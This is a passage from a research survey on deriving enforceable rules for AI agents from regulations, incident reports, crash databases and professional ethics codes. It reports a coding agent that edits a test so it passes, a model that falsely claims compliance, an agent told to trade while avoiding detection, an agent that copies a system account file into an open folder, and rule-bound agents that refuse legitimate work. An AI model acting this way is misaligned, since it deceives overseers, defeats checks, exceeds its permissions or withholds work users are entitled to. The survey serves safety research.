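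The models' overall scores ranged from 60.6% to 70.9% with neutral names. Because half the trades were manipulative, a monitor that flagged every trade would score 66.7%. Two of the four models scored below that, and the other two scored only slightly above it. A surveillance team would still prefer Claude Fable's output to a list of every trade, since about three quarters of its alerts were correct.

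Logistic regression scored 89.2% overall using 17 numbers calculated from the same records. It was trained on 900 labelled trades from the same generator, whereas the language models had no examples. Its perfect scores suggest that the artificial schemes leave very regular traces. Real manipulators can change their methods, so a detector trained this way might do much worse on a live market.

A firm could block its agent from cancelling more than, for example, 90% of its large orders. That rule is easy to check, but it would stop some honest traders who update their prices often, and a spoofer could evade it by cancelling 89%. An AI agent's instructions may offer better evidence of purpose than its trades do. In one prompt, Luo and colleagues told the agent to maximise profit "while avoiding detection", and an investigator who found that instruction in a firm's files would not need a statistical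 model to infer purpose. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, given how easily DeepSeek's model generated claims of compliance. Luo and colleagues do not infer intent from forbidden orders.

### Bright lines and the client's best interest

Limits such as the 4.5% capital rule are bright lines, so once people agree on the definitions, they can calculate whether a firm complied. Other financial rules are standards, which require someone to judge the whole situation. For example, the FCA's Handbook requires investment firms to act "honestly, fairly and professionally in accordance with the best interests of its client", and suitability rules require advice to fit the client's aims, finances and tolerance for loss.

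An engineer can turn part of a standard into bright-line rules. A gate could stop an investment agent from recommending anything until the client's income, savings and goals are on file, and it could cap shares at 30% of a cautious client's portfolio. But the 30% cap is the firm's choice, not a legal requirement. The gate would approve a portfolio with 25% in shares even if the client needed all the money for a house deposit in three months, and it would reject one with 40% even if the client had a secure pension and wanted to leave the investments to a grandchild. A human adviser could spot both problems in a short conversation.

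Bright-line rules can also leave out relevant facts. A mortgage of 4.4 times income does not count towards the 15% limit, even if the borrower has just told the agent that their employer is closing. A duty to act in the borrower's interest would cover that case, but the agent's gate would need a predicate for it, and the lender's database may have no field for what the borrower said.

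## Turning incident and accident reports into rules and tests

An incident report describes one event, whereas a regulation already contains a general instruction, even if the wording is vague. To turn the report into a rule, someone has to infer what caused the event, under what general condition it would happen again, and what the agent should have done instead. The report is often of little help here because it contains no cases in which the same action turned out well.

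Suppose a household robot puts a fork in a microwave, switches it on and starts a fire. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) used GPT-5 to write rules for hazards like this, and some were too narrow or too broad. A rule against "put metal fork in microwave" would still let the robot heat a steel bowl. The condition "microwave may cause a fire hazard" covers the bowl, but it could also stop the robot from cooking a potato. A better condition is metal inside a running microwave. Most people who cook would choose that one immediately, but they would be using knowledge from outside the report, since the fire fits all three conditions equally well. GPT-5 also had trouble choosing a safer action. For example, it proposed "restore deleted file", which the agent usually couldn't do.

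### One failure in five fields

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) uses a fixed form for these inferences. It works from traces, step-by-step records of what coding agents did. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. A test fails because of the bug, and the agent edits the test until it passes, so the bug remains and the test can no longer detect it.

Their system, AgentGuard, first summarises the failure as a finding. This records the context, the action, the outcome, the stage of the work and the supporting evidence, such as the test output and the edited lines. The system then turns the finding into a rule with five fields:

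```
when      the job is to fix source code, and a test reveals the bug
do not    edit the test's expected result to make it pass
unless    the user has asked for the test itself to be corrected
instead   repair the source code, then run the test again
apply at  changing the project; checking the result
```

The "when", "do not" and "apply at" fields come directly from the finding, but the other two take more inference. Nobody in this trace wanted the test changed, so the trace can't show that changing a test is sometimes right. The exception for incorrect tests comes from programmers' knowledge that tests can contain mistakes. Without it, the rule would stop an agent from correcting a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5.

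AgentGuard drew one finding from each of 461 traces and merged the resulting rules into 15. It merged a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule covered the same cases without restricting any additional legitimate work. The final rules include diagnosing a failed command before retrying it once, and checking that a file path exists instead of inventing a substitute. An experienced programmer could probably have written many of them without reading any traces, but the traces show which mistakes agents make.

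Before using a tool, the agent decides what type of work it is about to do and loads only the rules for that type. The rules are instructions to the model. AgentGuard does not intercept tool calls, so an agent that ignores the rule about tests can still edit the test.

### Fewer bad runs and more refusals

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks that they had not used to write them. The agent was Claude Code running a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Three people reviewed all 600 runs.

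| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The "planted problem" in the second row is a trap that the benchmark's designers put in every task, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist, so the 69% is not the failure rate for ordinary programming. The rules came from failures on the same kinds of traps and might help less elsewhere.

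The agent overrefused in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules. Often it failed to carry on with the rest of the job after a rule had stopped one step. The drop in finished legitimate work, from 49% to 42%, was not statistically significant, but reviewers attributed lost legitimate work to the rules in 55 runs.

The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. The experiment also didn't compare the rules with a generic list of cautions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from studying past failures. That comparison would be worth making because Zhang and colleagues found that randomly sampled rules helped coding agents about as much as rules that people had selected.

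An engineer could enforce part of the test rule with a gate that blocks edits to test files unless the user has asked for them. But programmers often add new tests when they fix a bug, and the gate would block those too. To allow new tests but block weakened ones, the gate would need a predicate for whether an edit makes a test less strict, which is much harder to write.

### A blocking rule after each incident

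AIR, the system built by Xiao and colleagues, does block actions. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, into an unprotected folder. A developer has already written an incident rule for this. Whenever the agent runs Python code, its model checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected place. The agent deletes the copy, looks for others and ends the task. It then writes a second rule to prevent a repeat:

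```
trigger   the agent is about to run Python code
check     the plan involves copying system files
          to a user's folder
response  block
```

In AIR, a rule's condition is an English sentence rather than a Python predicate, as in AgentSpec. The agent's own model checks whether its plan meets the condition, and if the model finds that it does, AIR stops the call. But a model that fails to detect the danger in a plan may also fail to detect that the plan matches the rule.

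This rule is also both too broad and too narrow. It would block the agent from copying a harmless configuration template out of a system folder, but it might not cover an agent that reads the account list and pastes it into the report.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times and let the agents add or revise blocking rules after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Blocking rules |
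|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot (simulated) | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browsing | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules prevented 54 coding incidents, so each must have covered several tasks. But the tasks stayed the same, so the later rounds mostly show that the agents stopped repeating known incidents. Dai and Wang's test was harder because they kept their evaluation tasks separate.

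AIR flagged none of 50 safe household tasks as incidents, even though they were chosen to closely resemble the dangerous ones, with a potato in place of the fork. It also flagged none of 35 safe browsing tasks, though the agent completed only eight of them. These figures cover the incident checks, and there is no separate count of how often the new blocking rules stopped legitimate work. The checks made safe household tasks take 44% longer and safe browsing tasks 40% longer.

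AIR needs a description of each type of incident in advance, so it is better at moving a known check earlier than at discovering new kinds of harm. GPT-5 could write these descriptions from a few examples, and AIR used them to detect 85% of coding incidents, 96% of household ones and 89% of browsing ones. An incident still has to happen once before AIR can move the check earlier, and an agent can't undo some incidents, such as posting a private file online.

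### When a rule is no longer needed

Rules written after incidents tend to accumulate. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed one collection of files for six weeks. The files covered the author's job applications, language study and personal deadlines, and three AI agent tools edited them daily. The author's policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check after any mistake that could plausibly recur. The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it to 11,877 words, but it had grown to 15,122 by the end of the study.

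The author recorded 118 failures. The largest group was 48 cases of outdated documentation, although 35 of those were found on one day of auditing. Other failures included false statements by an agent and risky commands.

Some fixes caused new problems. One check was meant to block `git reset --hard`, a command that can erase uncommitted work. It searched for that exact text, so it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it missed `git reset --hard` when an agent put another option after `git`.

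To test whether old fixes still mattered, the author recreated the files as they were just before five of the failures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each original task three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Old failure | Fix | Failures without fix | Failures with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that had been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
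| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped out unsaved notes | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

Three of the four testable failures did not recur, even without the fix, but only the reversed decision properly tests whether the rule is still needed. In the cover-letter task, a written ban on the dash stayed in place in both conditions. In the notes task, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block. The fifth task produced no result because the agent thought a deadline was close and followed another rule for putting off non-essential work.

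Three runs are also very few, since a failure that happens half the time would not appear in any of them one time in eight. Some of the original mistakes may have been rare, and they happened with different models than the replays used. The replays cover five of the 118 failures, all from one person's files.

The author's records also give some reason to doubt that old failures had mostly gone away. After a fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. The other 71 cases were too recent or too poorly documented to tell. "The same kind" is a loose category, and recurrences are easier to record than their absence, but the figures show that many of these problems were still happening.

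The more useful result is that rules can be retested cheaply. All 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and replaying the original task after an upgrade. The number of replays needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. To be 95% confident that failures happen in fewer than 1% of runs, an engineer needs about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost around $35 at the same price. That would be excessive for a rule about dashes. A check that prevents lost work may be worth keeping even if no replay fails, because it costs almost nothing to run.

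### Crash reports as simulated tests

Road-safety agencies hold thousands of crash reports, which researchers have mostly used to build tests for automated vehicles rather than rules. A test requires less inference than a rule because it has to recreate the situation but doesn't have to specify the safer action.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to turn crash reports from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, into simulations. In one report, a driver fell asleep, drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming car. GPT-4o mini uses the written summary and the sketch of the crash to fill in a form with the weather, the road, each vehicle's type, position and behaviour, and the traffic rule broken. Ordinary code converts the form into Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, and runs the scene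 in a simulator. Autoware, an open-source driving system, controls one of the cars.

On 50 reports, the forms were 97% to 100% accurate, depending on the field. Two people also compared 20 simulated scenes with the originals. For the best two groups of scenes, more than 80% of their ratings were a full match.

But the reports leave out much of what a simulator needs. The form has no field for speed, so the software uses 10 m/s (36 km/h) by default, with some random variation. If the sleeping driver's crash happened at 108 km/h, the real braking distance would have been nine times as long as in the simulation. When the report doesn't make the other vehicle's direction clear, the software assumes it was oncoming, because that is the most dangerous case. The engineers supplied these defaults to make the scene runnable.

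Safa and colleagues report that their scenes consistently triggered the intended traffic violations across 2,000 random variations. This consistency is good evidence that the scenes reproduce the crash, but it is less clearly useful in a test, because a scene that always ends in a violation can't distinguish a good driving system from a bad one. One scene includes the brake failure from the original report, which forces a car into a junction where it should have stopped.

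*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) started with 387 California reports involving automated vehicles. The researchers removed rear-end collisions, leaving 180 reports, then grouped similar cases and dropped simple ones, leaving 33. A language model correctly identified the number of other road users in 96.9% of cases, their behaviour in 90.2% and their positions in 87.8%. After people corrected the errors, 31 of the 33 simulated scenes (93.9%) matched their reports. The researchers then varied the weather, speeds and traffic to produce 4,373 scenes, of which they kept 1,832. In those, Autoware behaved unexpectedly 1,788 times, including 179 collisions. Most of the rest were jerky or unnatural movements.

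Txt2Sce may have discarded useful evidence by removing rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis of early California reports by Favarò and colleagues, which found that in most crashes another vehicle hit the automated one from behind. The driver behind is often to blame, but an automated car that brakes abruptly and needlessly could also cause such crashes. A rule about unnecessary braking would have to come from the reports that Txt2Sce leaves out.

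In *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), 92% of reconstructions from 50 NHTSA reports produced a crash, compared with 8% when a language model wrote the scene directly. But CrashAgent is designed to achieve a high crash rate, since it searches for speeds and timings that make the right vehicles collide. The number of lanes is a more independent check, and CrashAgent got it right in only 49.5% of 100 reports. An extra lane in the reconstruction could give a driver an escape route that didn't exist in the real accident.

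CrashAgent can also help derive rules. It asks a language model who was at fault, then changes that road user's actions in the simulation until the crash no longer happens. If a driver would have avoided the crash by yielding at the junction, "yield at the junction" is a candidate rule. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing the other driver's behaviour can also prevent the crash. The simulation shows which actions would have prevented the crash, but someone still has to use traffic law to decide which driver should have taken them.

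### Aviation reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 studies of aviation text, more than half of which used these reports. The studies mainly sorted reports by topic, answered questions about them or looked for causes. The older methods did poorly at identifying causes, and one of them assigned the right category to 44% of reports.

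*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports to generate new hazard scenarios for safety analysts. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as an emergency landing. A language model then lists contributing factors, such as icing, darkness and a failed flight computer, and writes an account of how they combined.

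In the configuration that the researchers selected, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced invalid output 13% of the time. To measure realism, they compared each valid set of factors with the most similar real report it had not seen, using

*d* = 1 − (factors in both) / (factors in either)

so that 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. The average was 0.54. Two reports with ten factors each would score about that if they shared six. This was no worse than specialised search methods, to a statistically significant degree, but the measure has an odd consequence for a tool meant to suggest new hazards. A scenario that copied an old report would get a perfect score, while a plausible danger that nobody had reported would do badly.

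To make the output more consistent, Mascia and colleagues also tried a version in which a search algorithm chooses the factors and the model writes only the account. This eliminated the invalid sets of factors. In both versions, the output contains no instructions for a pilot or an agent, and a human analyst decides whether the hazard is credible and how serious it is.

### Databases that have not become gates

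*ICAT* (2026) comes closer to extracting rules from accidents. It records the trigger, the harm and a preventive constraint for each of 350 risks, then reverses the constraints to create dangerous situations. These situations test how well world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions, predict physical danger. Only 42 of the risks came from incident reports, while the other 308 came from safety standards and guidance, where experts had already done the generalising. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) revises a driving system's safety rules when their results don't match how the system behaved, but it starts with existing rules, not accident reports.

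No known study turns an accident database into rules that a gate enforces on an agent, although one may exist. AgentGuard and AIR show that parts of the process work for software agents, but the researchers had important advantages over a crash investigator. Their records contained every command the agent gave, and they could rerun the task to see whether a rule helped.

### What the reports leave out

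Accident databases are a biased sample of what goes wrong. Mascia and colleagues point out that voluntary aviation reports favour hazards that somebody noticed and survived, so catastrophic accidents are under-represented. Crash databases leave out drivers who braked in time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's records omit small mistakes that the author corrected in conversation but didn't log.

Near-miss reports are particularly useful for writing rules because they can record the safer action, whereas a crash report shows what failed and investigators may have to guess what would have worked. In one of the aviation reports, a crew got a warning about the wing's leading edge, declared an emergency, worked through the checklist and landed.

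US operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA, including many that would be too minor to report to the police. Jang combined these filings into 2,450 separate incidents. Only 384 involved a visible or worse injury, an airbag deployment or damage that led to the other vehicle being towed. Counting any tow would raise the number to 1,052, but this is misleading because companies also tow their own cars when the software can't resume driving. Companies also record driverless cars differently: Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 finds 455 Waymo incidents and only one from another company.

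The written accounts can mislead a language model about the cause of a crash. From the operators' descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the crash type in 74.4% of the cases Jang could check. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified this in only seven. It tended to follow the operator's framing, even when told to rely on the contact points alone. The accounts also omitted important facts. In 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag, the model classified the crash as not needing a police report, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. A system that extracted rules from these descriptions would have the same two problems.

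The databases also lack exposure data, meaning how often people or agents did the same thing without an accident. Suppose the shop's agent handled 100,000 refunds by chat and 100 by email, and its incident file contains 40 wrong refunds from chat and five from email. The error rates are 0.04% and 5%, so email is the more dangerous channel, but an engineer who saw only the incident file might start with a rule for chat. For automated vehicles, only a few operators publish the mileage needed for this calculation. Jang therefore compares the mix of crash types for automated vehicles with that for human drivers, and makes no claim about which group crashes more often.

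A company that runs its own agents can collect much of this missing information. A gate's log of blocked calls records near misses, and the log of completed calls provides the exposure data. Engineers can also test a new rule for overblocking by running it on the completed calls before it goes live, as NOMOS does with old customer conversations. They couldn't do this with a file of failures alone, because it has none of the good work that the rule might block.

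## Professional codes and ethical norms

Professional codes, unlike accident reports, start from general duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy or avoiding conflicts of interest, but leave out most of what those duties require in a particular case. Regulations can be vague too, but many name a document, deadline or threshold that an inspector can check. Drafters of codes write for readers who have years of training and can ask a colleague when unsure. The preamble to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which US states base their rules for lawyers, describes them as "rules of reason" to be read in light of their purpose.

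### Two clauses

Opinion 2.1.1 of the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* covers informed consent. A physician should assess whether the patient can understand the relevant information and make a voluntary decision. The physician should explain the diagnosis, the purpose of the treatment, and the risks and benefits of every option, including no treatment. The physician should then record the conversation and the decision. In an emergency, the physician may begin treatment without consent if the patient cannot take part in the decision and no surrogate is available.

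Suppose a hospital's agent can book operations, and engineers want a gate that tests `consented(patient, operation)`. Someone has to decide how long consent lasts, whether consent to keyhole surgery covers a switch to open surgery, how to test whether the patient understood, and how long to keep phoning the patient's daughter before she counts as unavailable.

Rule 1.7 of the *Model Rules* forbids a lawyer to represent a client if there is a "concurrent conflict of interest". A conflict exists if representing the client would be directly adverse to another client, or if there is "a significant risk" that the lawyer's other duties or own interests will materially limit the representation. The lawyer may still represent the client if four conditions are met: the lawyer reasonably believes that they can represent every affected client competently, the law allows it, the clients are not making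 claims against each other in the same proceeding, and each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

A law firm's intake agent would need a numerical threshold for "significant", or a person to ask, and a way to determine who counts as a client. According to the official comments, a company's lawyer does not necessarily represent its parent or subsidiary, so searching company names is not enough to identify the clients. The agent also cannot meet the first condition alone, because that condition concerns what a lawyer reasonably believes.

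### The SLEEC method

The most developed method for turning such duties into rules is called SLEEC, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on a robot that helps people dress at home.

The rule writers first choose the principles that matter for the job, here autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. They draw on laws, professional codes, ethical theory and local custom, and do not rank the principles in advance. They then pick proxies for each principle that the robot can act on, such as obtaining consent and following instructions for autonomy. Next they match each proxy to the robot's capabilities, such as recognising speech, moving the curtains or calling a support team. A rule about distress is useless if the robot cannot detect distress, so this step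 may show that the robot needs another sensor.

The match between instructions and curtains gives a first rule: when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. The rule writers then look for harm that this could cause. Neighbours might see the user undressed, so they add an exception, called a defeater. They check the longer rule again and notice that a refusal could cause the user great distress, so they add another:

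```
when    the user asks for the curtains to be opened
then    open them
unless  the user is undressed
        in which case keep them closed and explain why
unless  the user is highly distressed
        in which case open them
```

Townsend and colleagues put psychological harm above privacy here. Another group might rank them differently, because a confused and frightened person may later be mortified that the neighbours saw them.

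The same pattern lets privacy yield to a medical emergency. The dressing robot can call its support team by voice or video, and voice is the more private choice when the user may be undressed. A rule for these calls might be:

```
when    UserNeedsHelp     then CallSupportByVideo
unless  userUndressed     then CallSupportByVoice
unless  medicalEmergency  then CallSupportByVideo
```

The team gets only audio if the user is half-dressed and has bruised an elbow, but gets video if the user collapses. The robot has to infer `medicalEmergency` from a smartwatch and its cameras. A sensitive setting will sometimes show strangers an undressed person who has only sat down hard, while a less sensitive one will sometimes leave the team without video when the user has collapsed and is silent. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how much privacy to trade for safety, and may not have attended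 any of the discussions about the rule.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) includes a rule of this kind for DAISY, a hospital triage robot. The robot must not examine patients of a certain religion unless they direct otherwise or there is a medical emergency. The emergency only lifts the ban, like an `unless` clause in Cedar. A separate rule requires an examination within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. So if a stressed patient has a medical emergency, neither rule requires an examination, though another of DAISY's 26 rules might.

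### What "unless" means

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate these sentences into ordinary logic, without the special operators of deontic logic. "A unless B, in which case C" becomes

(¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)

so if B is false, A applies, and if B is true, C applies. They read a second "unless" as an exception to the first exception. In the curtain rule, distress therefore matters only if the user is undressed.

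This reading can have odd results. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use it for a robot that coaches diabetes patients through exercises. When the patient stops, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
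2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it ends the session and alerts a nurse.

If a patient finishes every repetition and then feels chest pain, the first exception doesn't apply, so the robot shows the next exercise without checking the third. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and leave severe problems to other parts of the robot's software.

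*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) defines the SLEEC language differently. Under its definition, the outermost exception whose condition is true decides what the robot does, so a robot following the same sentence would alert the nurse. An ethicist who approved the English wording could not tell from it which of the two ways the robot would behave.

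### Checking for conflict and redundancy

Once the rules are in a formal language, a solver can look for problems between them. Calinescu and colleagues work through two rules for a home-care robot, which in plain words are:

```
R2  smoke alarm sounds:    call for help in 2 minutes or less
R3  person lying on floor: call for help in 4 minutes or less;
                           if the person does not assent,
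                           make no call for 4 minutes
```

Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. R2 requires a call by 12:03, but R3 forbids any call before 12:04. The checker reports the conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute.

That removes the contradiction, but the user's refusal now binds the robot for only a minute. The refusal can also delay a call about a fire, although the user refused help only for the fall. Separate actions for reporting a fall and reporting a fire would fit the user's wishes better.

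A second check is whether the rules stop the robot from doing something it was built to do. R3 does, because an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot cannot call an ambulance for someone who urgently needs one. The repaired rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. To apply it, the robot needs a new capability for checking responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a reply.

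The checker also finds redundant rules. For example, suppose one rule has the robot signal that it will open the curtains, and another has it open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that allows 30 minutes from the request then adds nothing. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but someone may later edit one rule and forget the other. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain such findings to people who don't read formal logic.

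A solver treats names as arbitrary symbols. If one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning, it finds no conflict unless someone adds the fact that a muted robot cannot give warnings. Feng, Marsso and colleagues asked GPT-4 to supply such unwritten facts for nine systems, and reviewers accepted 53 of its 103 suggestions. With those added, the checker found 13 more defects, nine of them in DAISY's rules. People still had to review the suggestions because about half were wrong, and this took between four and 30 minutes per system.

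### Who writes the rules, and how well the method works

Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, clinicians, advocacy groups, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and members of the public to take part, but the published evaluations involve a narrower group. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems. All eight co-authored the paper but had no part in developing the checker.

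| Problem found | Number |
|---|---|
| The rules fail to prevent a harm that someone had listed | 38 |
| Two or three rules conflict in some situation | 20 |
| A rule is redundant | 8 |
| The rules block one of the system's purposes | 2 |

These counts add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The checker also raised six false alarms and took less than a minute per system. The writers had already reviewed the rules by hand, so the 20 conflicts are good evidence that people miss problems a solver can find. The largest group depends more on the people involved, because the checker can only test for harms that somebody thought to list. The study had no control group.

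In a small comparison by Feng, Marsso and colleagues, a lawyer and a doctor followed the SLEEC method without the checker and wrote 57 rules for a dementia-care robot. The rules contained more than 30 conflicts and redundancies. Teams with the checker removed all the defects it found, but took at least twice as long.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested whether their exercise robot's software follows its rules. In 750 randomly generated situations, it chose the required action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the test doesn't show whether the rules are good. Four academics who publish on SLEEC reviewed the rules and disagreed about one that withholds a patient's data when consent hasn't been given. Two thought it protected autonomy, while a third thought it only met a legal requirement, and the researchers sided with the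 third. This classification doesn't change the robot's behavior, but it could matter if someone later proposes an exception.

No patients or nurses took part in that review. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* objects more broadly that letting a chosen group select a robot's norms is paternalistic, because it can impose on users what others have decided is good for them. Wider consultation would help only partly, since a majority of patients can also be wrong about what one patient wants.

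### Ethical guidance in software repositories

Software developers have started writing ethical guidance for agents without any formal method. Many projects include an AGENTS.md file, which holds instructions for coding agents. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) searched for AGENTS.md files with ethical content, inspected 25 repositories and published excerpts from six.

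The guidance ranges from very vague to testable. One file tells the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", such as keeping a human in the loop and being transparent, but not what to do differently or when. Another calls for sustainability, meaning less data and battery use. A third tells the agent to write for people whose first language isn't English, which an LLM judge could assess roughly. The most specific file lists names such as John Smith, Lakshmi Patel and Ahmed Hassan and tells the agent to check for "different outcomes for same qualifications but different names". An engineer could decide how large a difference matters, then automatically run this check on, say, a hiring program before accepting the agent's code.

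Treude and colleagues describe all six as turning principles into machine-interpretable constraints. That seems too generous, because all but the test with names would need much more work before a program could evaluate them. Even that test applies to the software the agent produces, not to the agent's own conduct. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how common each kind is. The study also did not measure whether agents obey them.

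### Judgment replaced by a proxy

The main objection to turning professional codes into machine-checkable rules is that professional duties call for judgment, and a rule replaces that judgment with something easier to measure. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* discusses the work of the philosopher Joan Tronto, who argues that general principles are too broad to justify particular acts of care. On that view, a rule derived from such a principle has the wrong basis. Townsend and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that applying a principle "always involves judgement" and do not believe that anyone can list every exception in advance.

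R3 clearly illustrates the problem. Assent was a reasonable proxy for autonomy, but it failed when the person on the floor was unconscious and could not give it. The checker detected this because someone had recorded that the robot must be able to summon help. A less dramatic failure, such as a user agreeing to everything because the robot intimidates them, might never be included in the list of harms.

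*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment after two therapies have failed. In one version, the agent recommends palliative care against the patient's wishes. In the other, it gives the treatment, and the patient dies of its effects. The agent would comply with a consent rule in both versions, because it never treats the patient without consent.

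A more modest defence of rules is that some duties have a core that a program can check, such as disclosing a fact, asking for consent or referring the case to someone qualified. Townsend and colleagues similarly argue that rules can capture certain key features of a principle without exhausting it. A gate that enforces this core only has to stop the agent from skipping a step that every competent professional would take. It doesn't need to decide whether the agent acted well.

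For the consent clause, the gate could block a booking until a clinician has recorded the conversation, each option discussed and the patient's decision. This would stop an agent from booking surgery based only on a referral letter, but it would not detect that a patient signed while sedated or under pressure from a relative. Under the emergency exception, the agent could alert a doctor, who would decide whether to treat without consent. Bisson and colleagues likewise propose that high-risk or irreversible decisions trigger human intervention, but they have not tested the idea.

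The conflict clause also has a checkable core:

```
block accept_client(new_client, matter)
   if possible_conflict(new_client, matter)
      and not (lawyer_approved(matter)
               and all_affected_consented_in_writing(matter))
```

Here `possible_conflict` could search the firm's records for the opponent's name and related companies. The search can be overly broad, because a lawyer can dismiss a false match in a few minutes. The gate would reliably stop the agent from accepting a case against an existing client, which may be the most embarrassing mistake it could make. But if a lawyer's sister owned the opposing company and the lawyer hadn't declared this, the gate would miss the conflict and the case wouldn't be referred.

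Even the core steps can conflict. One client may be unable to give informed consent without information that the firm must keep confidential for another. Under the official comments to Rule 1.7, if the second client refuses to allow the disclosure, the lawyer cannot properly ask the first for consent. The firm then has to turn down the new work because it cannot get valid consent. An agent that treats the missing signature as an obstacle might keep asking the first client to sign. If the client did, the gate would detect written consent on file, even though that consent was invalid.

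## How much of a policy a machine can check

A program can check part of each of the consent and conflict rules, but the rest needs judgment. Hong and colleagues measured how much of whole policies for AI agents a program can check. They first needed policies with requirements clear enough to test, and they found very few.

### Benchmarks without rules

In a review of 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents with tools, 49 (61%) gave the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 19 (24%) gave it only broad goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". So 85% of the benchmarks stated no requirement that anyone could verify. Five had rules that applied to all of the agent's work, two had rules for single tasks, and the remaining five were unclear.

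The AgentHarm benchmark requires agents to refuse to forge a passport but doesn't include that rule in their instructions. Few people would object to this requirement, but other unstated requirements conflict. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask permission before it shares private information, while MPCI requires it to judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate. Even within CRMArenaPro, no single rule fits two questions about a sales lead that have almost the same wording, because the agent is supposed to refuse one and answer the other.

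All five benchmarks with general rules test agents that have a narrow job and few tools. It is much easier to list what an airline desk agent must not do than what a general assistant must not do. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow jobs have no general rules.

### Three policies, sentence by sentence

Hong and colleagues analysed the 120-sentence airline policy from τ²-bench and the 18-sentence policy from CAR-bench, a test for in-car voice assistants. The other three benchmarks with general rules also covered customer service, so the researchers created a policy for a medical-records agent instead. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a simulated records system with 100 patient profiles and 300 physician-written tasks, such as documenting a blood pressure or ordering potassium. It tests ability, and its server has no security of its own.

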